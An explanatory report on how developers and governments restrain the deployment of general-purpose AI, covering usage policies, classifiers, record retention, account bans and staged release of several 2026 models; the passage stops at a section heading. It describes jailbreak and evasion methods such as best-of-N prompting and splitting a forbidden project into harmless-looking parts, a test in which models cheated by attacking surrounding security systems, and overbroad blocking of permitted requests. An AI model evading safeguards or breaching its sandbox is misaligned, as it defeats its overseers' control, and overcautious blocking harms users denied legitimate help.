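# Holding back the deployment of general-purpose AI in health care, defence and other sectors

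## What general-purpose AI is, and where its spread can be stopped

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task in many fields without being rebuilt for each. The same model can draft a letter to a patient, summarise an intelligence report, check a loan application and write computer code. Hospitals, armed forces, banks and ordinary offices now use such systems. The company that trained a model has some power to stop or slow its spread into a field where it may do harm. Governments also have some power, through their authority over that company and over the people who use the model.

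The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI by contrast with software that serves a single function or domain. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a legal definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, a general-purpose model shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. A model counts whether its maker sells it or gives it away. Neither definition sets an exact boundary. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which produce text, sound, images or video, as the typical example, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts programs that predict the structure of proteins, because biologists can adapt them to related problems. Most of the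 debate about hospitals and armed forces concerns language models.

### Why a model moves so easily between sectors

These models are general because of how developers train them. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and at first controls it. Training begins with a very large and mixed body of text, images or sound. The model makes predictions about this material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it after each error. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The connection strengths, called weights, are a long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A second round of training shapes how the model answers and what it declines to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of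 millions of dollars. The developer spends most of that money before anyone has decided whether the model will be used for tasks such as reading hospital notes or military supply returns.

People use AI models through systems, which combine one or more models with an interface, filters, and links to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around the model GPT-5. The distinction matters for control because most of what changes between sectors is in the system, while the model's weights can stay the same.

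To help a hospital with discharge summaries, a software firm writes standing instructions for the model (use these headings, list the medicines, flag anything missing), connects it to the patient records, and signs a contract with the hospital. To give a military staff office a morning digest of incoming reports, a different firm writes different instructions for the same model, connects it to a different store of documents, and signs a contract with a ministry. Either firm may also train the model further on specialised examples, such as radiological images, but often does not need to. A program trained only to find tumours on one type of scan could not be adapted to produce the military digest.

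A general-purpose model that is easy to move into a new sector may not be fit for use there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems that do very well in pre-deployment tests often do worse in real conditions, which the tests only partly capture. A firm can therefore connect a model to patient records much faster than it can find out how the model behaves with them.

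### The chain from developer to user

Several other parties usually stand between the developer and the doctor or staff officer, and each has some power to stop the deployment but sees only part of it.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has the most direct power over its use. It can close a customer's account, block certain requests, or change the model for everyone at once. Where its contracts and privacy law allow, it may also be able to read customers' requests and the model's answers. But it cannot see the setting in which the model is used. A request to rank twelve patients by urgency reads the same in a teaching exercise as in an emergency department, and a request to summarise vehicle movements along a road could come from a traffic planner or from officers choosing targets.

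Many customers, though, buy the model from a cloud company, and the developer may then see nothing of how they use it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the service's manual, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS's *Data retention* qualifies this. Customers can choose a setting under which AWS stores nothing, but certain models are open only to customers who allow AWS to keep their data and share it with the developer. For some other models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS holds the traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse, without passing it on. Whether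 the developer can read a hospital's prompts therefore depends on the terms for the particular model. A developer that wanted to cut off one hospital would presumably have to ask AWS to do it, and might not know that the hospital was a customer.

The staff office's copy may run on a classified network, where the developer has even less control. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing of April 2026 in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a US appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon had deployed it. An earlier statement for the company, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), said that Anthropic can supply updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider, and that it cannot read what military users enter. US government lawyers had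 warned, in a filing that AFP saw and that The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says* reports, that Anthropic could attempt to disable its technology. The two sides were in litigation over the company's limits on military use, and each had an interest in its own version. Their claims are partly compatible, because a developer without a remote switch could still, in principle, hide a harmful change in an update, although the change would first have to get past the government's approval. On either version, a developer that came to regret a classified deployment could do little alone except withhold the next update.

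The software integrator, the firm that turns the model into a product for hospitals or military headquarters, can decline to build the product, leave out a function, or switch to another developer's model. It writes the model's instructions and sets up the data connections, but it knows much less about the model itself, because it depends largely on what the developer chooses to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how developers train, test and safeguard their most advanced models. The integrator usually states the product's intended use, which determines which rules apply in many sectors. Under the EU's definitions, the intended use is whatever the supplier has written in the user instructions, sales material and technical documents.

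The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority, such as a hospital or ministry. It can refuse to buy the system, restrict it to certain departments, or switch it off. It is also the only party in the chain that can compare the system's output with what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient came back within a week or a report turned out to be wrong. But it mostly cannot see why an output was bad, and it may not notice when an update changes the model's behaviour.

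The doctor or officer at the end of the chain can reject any single answer. This gives them control over individual decisions, if they have the time and knowledge to check the answers, but not over the deployment. They can even undo a restraint further up the chain, for instance by pasting a patient's notes into a public chatbot after the hospital has decided against buying one.

The developer can therefore stop more uses than anyone else but knows the least about any one of them, while people who know a use well can usually stop only their own.

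### Hosted access and published weights

All of this assumes that the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and that customers use the model over a network. With this hosted access, a customer may have only a chat application, or a programming interface through which its own software sends requests, or permission to train a version of the model further. In each case, the developer or its cloud partner holds the weights and can end the service.

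Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with R1. This makes the chain much shorter. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, which helps protect privacy because no patient data leaves the building. An army can also run one without telling anyone. Research groups and poorer countries can build on work they could never have paid for, and outsiders can examine the model for faults.

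Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or count on its safeguards staying in place. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but anybody who has kept a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. Users don't have to install the developer's fixes, and they can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also judges that risks spread across borders irreversibly once the weights are out, and calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation because prevention alone will not suffice. Developers have tried to make models that resist such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards the real-world value of these techniques as uncertain. It also puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind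 the best closed ones.

Hosted access does not fully contain a model's abilities either. In distillation, an engineer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Thieves could also steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

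The difference between hosted access and open weights matters most for timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed. Hosted access partly resolves this, because a developer can release a model, watch what happens, and shut off a use that goes badly. With open weights, the decision to publish is final and has to be made before most of the evidence exists.

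### What restraint can mean

People who argue about "holding back" AI often have different actions in mind. The simplest is to forbid a use, as when a developer's contract bars customers from using its model to choose targets, or a law bars a hospital from letting software make a diagnosis alone. Another is to delay the use. A developer may release a model to successively larger groups and look for faults between the steps, or a regulator may keep a product off the market until it has seen trial results. A third is to allow the use on conditions, such as a doctor's signature on every summary, a log of every query, or a test on the hospital's own patients.

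Withdrawal, in the ordinary sense, means removing a system that is already in use. It is the most disruptive option, because by then a hospital, for example, has retrained its staff and perhaps dropped the older procedure. The EU AI Act calls this a "recall", which covers taking a system out of service, disabling it or returning it to its supplier after deployers have received it. The Act uses "withdrawal" only for keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

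A developer can refuse or delay deployment as it likes until it publishes the model's weights. After that, it can attach conditions only through a licence, which it would have to enforce in court against users it may never identify, and it cannot withdraw the copies.

The effect of a restraint also depends on who imposes it. A developer can act through its contracts and its technical control of the model, within hours and in every country where it has customers. But it can bind only its own customers, and a customer it refuses may turn to a rival. A state can bind all the developers, cloud companies and hospitals under its jurisdiction, and punish those who disobey. It can order a model out of service, as the US executive did when it recalled two models in 2026. But its orders have less force abroad, and it sees even less of daily use than the developer does unless it compels someone in the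 chain to report.

States do not always favour restraint. They are often the customer, and the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

### The economic case for faster spread

Economists were studying technologies that serve many sectors long before language models existed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named them in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), giving the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as leading examples. In their account, a general-purpose technology is used in many sectors, can be improved a great deal, and makes invention in those sectors more productive. Electric motors, for example, became more valuable once factory owners redesigned their factories around them, and better motors made the redesign more worthwhile.

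They concluded from this mutual dependence that markets left to themselves will tend to produce too little of the technology, and too late. In an invented example, an improvement to a model costs its developer 100 and is worth 40 to each of five sectors, or 200 in total. If the developer can collect only 40 per cent of that value in fees, it expects 80 and does not make the improvement, even though society would gain from it. Users also tend to invest too little. A hospital that reorganises its records to suit AI adds to the demand for better models, which also benefit banks and law firms, but the hospital has no reason to count their benefit when it decides how much to spend.

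This is the oldest argument against restraint, and it goes further than the complaint that a ban deprives one sector of a useful tool. If the developer in the example collects 60 per cent, it now expects 120 and makes the improvement. If one of the five sectors is then closed to it, it expects only 96 and does not make the improvement, so the four open sectors lose it too. On this reasoning, a bar on AI in hospitals could leave people worse off even if they never use a hospital.

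The strength of the argument depends on what the restraint covers. Closing all of health care removes a large market, but a ban on one narrow use, such as weapons that select targets without a human decision, removes much less revenue and may not change the developer's plans. The calculation also counts only benefits that buyers and sellers don't capture. It leaves out harms they don't bear, as when a patient is given a wrong dose or a weapon hits a bystander and neither buyer nor seller pays for the injury. Where such harms are large, the same logic implies that buyers and sellers will deploy AI too fast.

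The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI has spread faster than many earlier technologies in some places, though unevenly across countries and regions. This does not settle whether Bresnahan and Trajtenberg are right, because they compare a technology's actual pace with the best pace for society, not with that of earlier technologies.

Sectors also adopt a new technology at different times. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) modelled an economy in which sectors adopt it one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end. They simulated how the order of adoption affects welfare and used the transistor as their historical case. A government that holds AI back in hospitals while its army buys it freely is in effect choosing an order of adoption.

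## Usage policies: how a developer forbids uses of its model

A developer that wants to forbid a use of its model usually starts by writing the ban into its terms of service. Most developers publish their forbidden and restricted uses as a usage policy, which customers accept when they open an account. They enforce the policy by training the model to refuse, screening requests as they arrive, keeping records and closing accounts. However broad the policy is, a developer can enforce it only against uses it can detect.

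### What three developers forbid

The table compares Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's rules on health advice, weapons and surveillance. It draws on Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. For Google, it uses the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to software firms that connect their products to Google's Gemini models.

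| Developer | Health advice | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditions: a qualified person reviews any diagnosis, treatment or triage recommendation, and the patient learns that AI produced it | Ban on design, production and testing, and on software for targeting and fire control | Ban on tracking people without consent, including facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management |
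| OpenAI | Conditions: a licensed professional takes part when a tool gives others tailored advice, and a human reviews high-stakes medical actions | Ban on development, procurement and use, conventional weapons included | Ban on real-time biometric identification in public; police and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Google | General policy: human supervision of automated decisions that damage a person's rights. Gemini terms: ban on clinical practice and medical advice | No clause names weapons; a general ban covers violence and illegal activity | Ban on tracking or monitoring people without consent |

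Anthropic's conditions on health advice would apply to a hospital that has the model rank patients by urgency. Someone with the training to judge the ranking and the authority to change it would have to review it. The conditions do not cover summarising notes for staff. An insurer may let the model approve care that a clinician has ordered, but a person has to review any refusal. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 framed these requirements around consumer-facing products, so the current version covers more of a hospital's internal work.

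Google's two documents differ more from each other than Anthropic's policy does from OpenAI's. The Gemini terms also exclude any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator, and the same sentence appeared in the May 2024 version, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024). That version did not apply to customers who used Google Cloud's services directly. A hospital could therefore face a flat ban or a set of conditions, depending on which of Google's sales channels it used.

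A lawful arms manufacturer would clearly break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules if it used their models to design a missile. Whether it would break Google's general policy is less clear, because it could argue that it was neither breaking the law nor inciting violence.

All three developers reserve the right to make exceptions, and governments are the most likely to get them. Anthropic may write separate restrictions into a government contract if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An older Anthropic help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gave the example of allowing foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies while still banning weapons design and domestic surveillance. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships do not rule out help with targeting, provided that people exercise "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. The published weapons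 bans are therefore firmer for private customers than for armies, which have the most obvious reason to want such uses and can negotiate their own terms.

### From the written policy to the customer

Many customers never sign anything with the developer. Anthropic extends its policy to people who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and to users of any product built on Claude. Integrators and hosts also pass the terms on. For example, Databricks, a data-software company, reprints a 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its own documentation. If a hospital breaks the rules through an integrator's product, the developer's most practical remedy is to press the integrator by threatening to cut off the product, which other hospitals also use.

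Until October 2022, OpenAI required software firms to submit their applications for approval before release, according to the list of changes in its usage policies. The following month it stopped requiring them to register and turned to monitoring for violations. Without a firm's description of its product, a developer that monitors has to infer the purpose from the requests. OpenAI still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement customers, and for companies that give third parties direct access to its models rather than just building them into their own applications.

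Identity checks restore a little of this knowledge. Anthropic was introducing them for "a few use cases" in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Anthropic also lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser safeguards through verification programmes. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name, but they cannot establish what a verified person will do with the answers.

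### Refusal and screening

Developers also train the model to refuse forbidden requests. In the second round of training, they show it such requests together with suitable refusals, and reward answers that follow the pattern. The model then tends to refuse wherever it runs, even if nobody monitors its use, but a change of wording can defeat this tendency. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one method of attack, best-of-N jailbreaking, which consists of sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. For illustration, if a model has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly complying with each attempt, and the attempts are independent, somebody who sends 500 variations has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

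A developer may also write a rule into its policy without training the model to follow it. When OpenAI added its clause on licensed advice in 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson advised clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for medical advice and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

A second barrier is the classifier, a separate program that reads a request or the model's answer and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that block some requests about hacking and sensitive biology in Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only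 to approved partners, but differs in the added safeguards.

Classifiers work best where the subject of a request is itself a warning sign, and a sector is much harder to recognise. For example, a nurse preparing for emergency work may ask how quickly an adult loses consciousness after a wound to the main artery of the leg. A student may ask the same question while revising, and so may an engineer at an arms maker who is estimating what a shell fragment does. All three can use the same words and need the same answer. The engineer can also split a project into parts that look harmless individually, such as code that follows a moving object in a video, which a wildlife film-maker might also want.

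A developer can identify the sector in which its model is used more easily from the information surrounding a question than from the question itself. If an integrator's standing instructions describe an assistant for hospital staff, the developer can reasonably guess that the sector is health care. This method relies on customers being honest, and an arms maker that wanted to evade a ban could leave such instructions out or write false ones.

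When forbidden requests are rare, even a good classifier can stop many more permitted requests than forbidden ones. In an invented example, a service receives one million requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are forbidden. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops 950 forbidden requests and misses 50, but it also stops 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Only about 9 per cent of the 10,940 requests it stops are forbidden.

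More generally, if a share *p* of requests is forbidden, and the classifier catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the fraction of stopped requests that are forbidden is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, this fraction depends mostly on *f*. Cutting the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it from 9 to 49 per cent. If only one request in 10,000 were forbidden, as might be true of a narrow ban on weapons design, the original classifier would correctly stop 95 requests a day and wrongly stop 9,999.

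A developer can run flagged requests through a slower, more careful check. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 900 forbidden requests and 100 permitted ones would remain flagged. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If one program misclassifies a nurse's question as a weapons question, the next probably will too.

The developer also has to decide how to treat users it blocks by mistake. Anthropic's system can pass a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so that the user still gets an answer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites the company's figure that this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. If the true rate is close to 5 per cent, most of those sessions probably involve users who broke no rule. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate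 a violation.

### Stored records as an enforcement tool

A program that judges one request at a time will miss misuse spread over many requests. Stored records let the developer look for it across days and accounts. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to allow prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, including customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems search the records for patterns, and approved staff may read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after the system has flagged it. Forrester noted that the rule overrode some customers' zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep the text after answering.

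Many customers in regulated industries found the retention rule difficult to accept. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some hold privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Within three months, the company relaxed the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. The headline slightly overstates the change, because 30-day retention was still the default in late November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could temporarily have zero retention for their internal business applications, but Anthropic could withdraw it in response to misuse.

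Anthropic's intended replacement leaves the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems still search them for serious misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. A bank would probably welcome an alert that a thief was using its password or that an employee was writing malicious software. The arrangement is much weaker when the customer itself is breaking the policy, because the alert then goes to the offender. Anthropic's usage policy still allows it to suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation, but it may have less evidence of one.

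### Account bans and what developers report about them

When a developer concludes that a customer has broken the rules, it can warn the customer or slow, suspend or ban the account. Google's automated systems scan traffic to the Gemini models, and the company follows up manually if a project's activity remains suspicious, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat offenders, who can then appeal, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

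Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. For the second half, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects company disclosures, gives Anthropic's figures as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. Bans had roughly doubled, which could mean more abuse, more users or better detection. About one appeal in thirty succeeded. This may mean that most bans were sound or that Anthropic seldom reverses its decisions, and the rate does not account for wrongly banned users who did not appeal. The totals also omit violations that Anthropic did not detect, and they do not separate bans by type of violation, such as weapons design or spam.

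In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the company found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the influence operator used more than one AI model. The operation therefore apparently continued without the help ChatGPT had refused to give.

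In other cases, the requests were ones any office might make. Accounts running fake personas asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and had it extract usernames and remove links from text, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) acknowledges that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, which had information that OpenAI did not.

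These reports are good evidence that developers find and ban some offenders, but poor evidence of how many, because developers choose which cases to report and outsiders cannot check the traffic. The cases here concern fraud and covert influence, so they help little in judging whether a developer would notice a hospital that skipped the required human review. The hospital's requests would look the same either way, since the review happens at the hospital after the model has answered.

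### Where the developer cannot see

Anthropic's court filing indicated that the developer loses most of these tools on a classified network. OpenAI accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials to have access instead, supplemented by audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. If a partner persistently departs from OpenAI's principles, the company may narrow, suspend or end the partnership, but it would first have to learn of the breach, perhaps from the customer, an inspector or a leak.

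*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how far controls on a running model depend on the operator's cooperation. It sorts twenty controls into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the readiness of each using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The study then assesses the controls against adversaries in four roles (the developer, the deployer, the end user, and anyone who retrains or builds on the model), each at three levels of capability. It found none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. The finding about states is still easy to believe, because a state that controls the machines running the model can also control their logs.

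Ansari found that controls on the surrounding platform can keep working even when a user's retraining removes the model's refusals. Published weights run without that platform, so the developer has only the licence to restrict how they are used.

Some licences include a usage policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, as well as work on guns and illegal weapons. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* includes the corresponding policy for that earlier model, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still applies when a firm retrains one of the health models in that collection.

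If a user breaches the restriction, the developer can do what any licensor can, which is to demand that the user stop, end the licence, and sue. It is unclear whether Meta or any other developer has ever sued a user over such a restriction. The developer would first have to discover a use that took place on somebody else's computers, and then find a court with jurisdiction over the user. A foreign army would probably also claim state immunity. The restriction has more effect on a large hospital group or a listed software company, whose lawyers read licences and whose business would suffer from a lawsuit.

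A developer can also give up this last control. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, described the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals, and quoted Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-technology body OpenUK, on the absence of "any commercial restrictions". Apache 2.0 does not limit the fields in which people may use the software, so an arms maker would not breach the licence by building Muse Glimmer into a weapon.

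## Staged release: who gets a model first, and what opens it to others

Staged release lets a developer control who gets access to a model and when, in addition to setting a usage policy for those who already have it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used versions of staged release for their most capable models in 2026. They chose early users mostly for their trustworthiness and their work in computer security. None of the three held a model back from health care or any other sector on the grounds that it was unready for that sector's work.

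### From GPT-2 to hosted models

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published the version with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers tested how credible readers found the text and how well software could detect it, and they looked for signs of misuse. In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

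OpenAI could not take back the published weights or keep others from doing the same work. Two computer science graduates published their own replica of the largest model in August, before OpenAI released the original.

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed giving people access to a hosted model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and their ability to copy or change it. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from a system that only its developer can use to one that is fully open. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders examine the system but gives the developer less control. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger version of the model each time. In 2026, developers instead gave one model to successively more people, or gave some people a version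 with fewer functions blocked.

### What happens at each step

The developer's own staff use a new model first. They measure its abilities and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI tested its model Astra on benchmarks and had experts set it against a hardened web browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. At this step the developer alone decides whether the model goes further. The developer can stop at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done in a test.

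Outside testers then look for weaknesses in the safeguards. They include security firms, members of the public who earn rewards for finding faults, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a reward programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on most requests. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that probably nobody can prevent such methods altogether, but that it could make them slow and costly enough to detect in time. The developer decides how much weight to give the testers' evidence and can end their access when the work is over.

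Vetted organisations get the model next and use it for real work. The developer learns whether the model helps them and which legitimate requests the safeguards block. The developer sets the conditions for access, sometimes in consultation with a government. If it later closes an organisation's account, the organisation keeps what it has learned, including any flaws it has found in other people's software.

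When the public gets the model, many more users test the safeguards, and the developer sees more jailbreaks and false alarms. The developer usually decides on public release too, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a preview that the US government had required. It also reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on the day of a US government order in June 2026. A developer that hosts its model can therefore reverse even a worldwide public release within hours, though this severely disrupts its customers. It cannot reverse the publication of weights, the last stage of release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the weights of any of the models below.

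### The stages of 2026

Each of the three developers has a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could search it for flaws. OpenAI's programme is Daybreak, and Google's is the Fairwind Program. The table draws mainly on the developers' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

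| Model | Who had access | How long | Criterion | What ended the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 Glasswing organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Nine weeks, 7 April to 9 June | Work on software that many others depend on | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough for a public version, Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | From 9 June, with an interruption | Anthropic's vetting, later by application | Still running in late November |
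| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak Access | From 3 September, for a planned few days | Membership of the programme | OpenAI's schedule for admitting paying users |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | "Alpha testers", including the US government | From September, with no fixed end | Responsibility for critical infrastructure | OpenAI planned to admit more defenders once it trusted the safeguards |
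| Gemini 4 Argon | Some of Fairwind's 650 or more partners | 13 days, 30 September to 13 October | Background checks and security terms | Google opened it to everyone |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own testers | Until 28 September | Staying within authorised tasks and reporting accurately | OpenAI shelved the model |

#### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, although the model was good at many things. The company attributed this skill to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software. Willison (2026) quoted the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely. The model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, is 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published one for a model it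 was not selling. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model card, says that Anthropic monitored the vetted partners for misuse but did not block their requests. Blocking requests would have defeated the purpose, since defenders looking for flaws make much the same requests as attackers.

In June Anthropic paired the public Fable 5 with Mythos 5, in which it lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. Companies outside Glasswing could then use the model for most tasks, losing only the functions that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic kept the pairing in later versions, replaced invitations with applications, and by late November had extended its programme for security teams to the Opus and Sonnet models.

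Better safeguards made the public release possible. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad blocking to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. Pressure to release early may therefore have led to more false alarms in the public version.

#### Astra

Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then it had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks", according to Fortune (2026).

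The company justified the release with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts on cyber subjects, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That left the classifiers to stop the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement two days later gave 48 per cent for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap between the models is large either way.

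OpenAI released Astra in quick steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described Daybreak organisations as the first group to get the model, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. The model thus reached the public despite OpenAI's highest risk rating, which led instead to stronger safeguards and a separate, slower release stage for the most dangerous functions. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that in November the company released two more models with the Critical rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT subscribers.

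#### Argon

Google restricted two smaller cyber models in July and September, then announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that only a subset of Fairwind partners got the model at first, and that paying customers would follow at an unspecified date. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google planned to use early testers' feedback to improve Argon's safeguards and was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October.

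Thirteen days may be enough for skilled testers to find the obvious faults in a set of safeguards, but it is very little time for the partners to find flaws in their own software, write fixes and get everybody to install them. Google described this repair work as a main purpose of early access when it launched the programme. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, called the early access period an "adaptation window". Defenders still have some time to adapt after the public gets the model, because the public version should still refuse to help attackers, but from then on they depend on those refusals.

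#### The model OpenAI shelved

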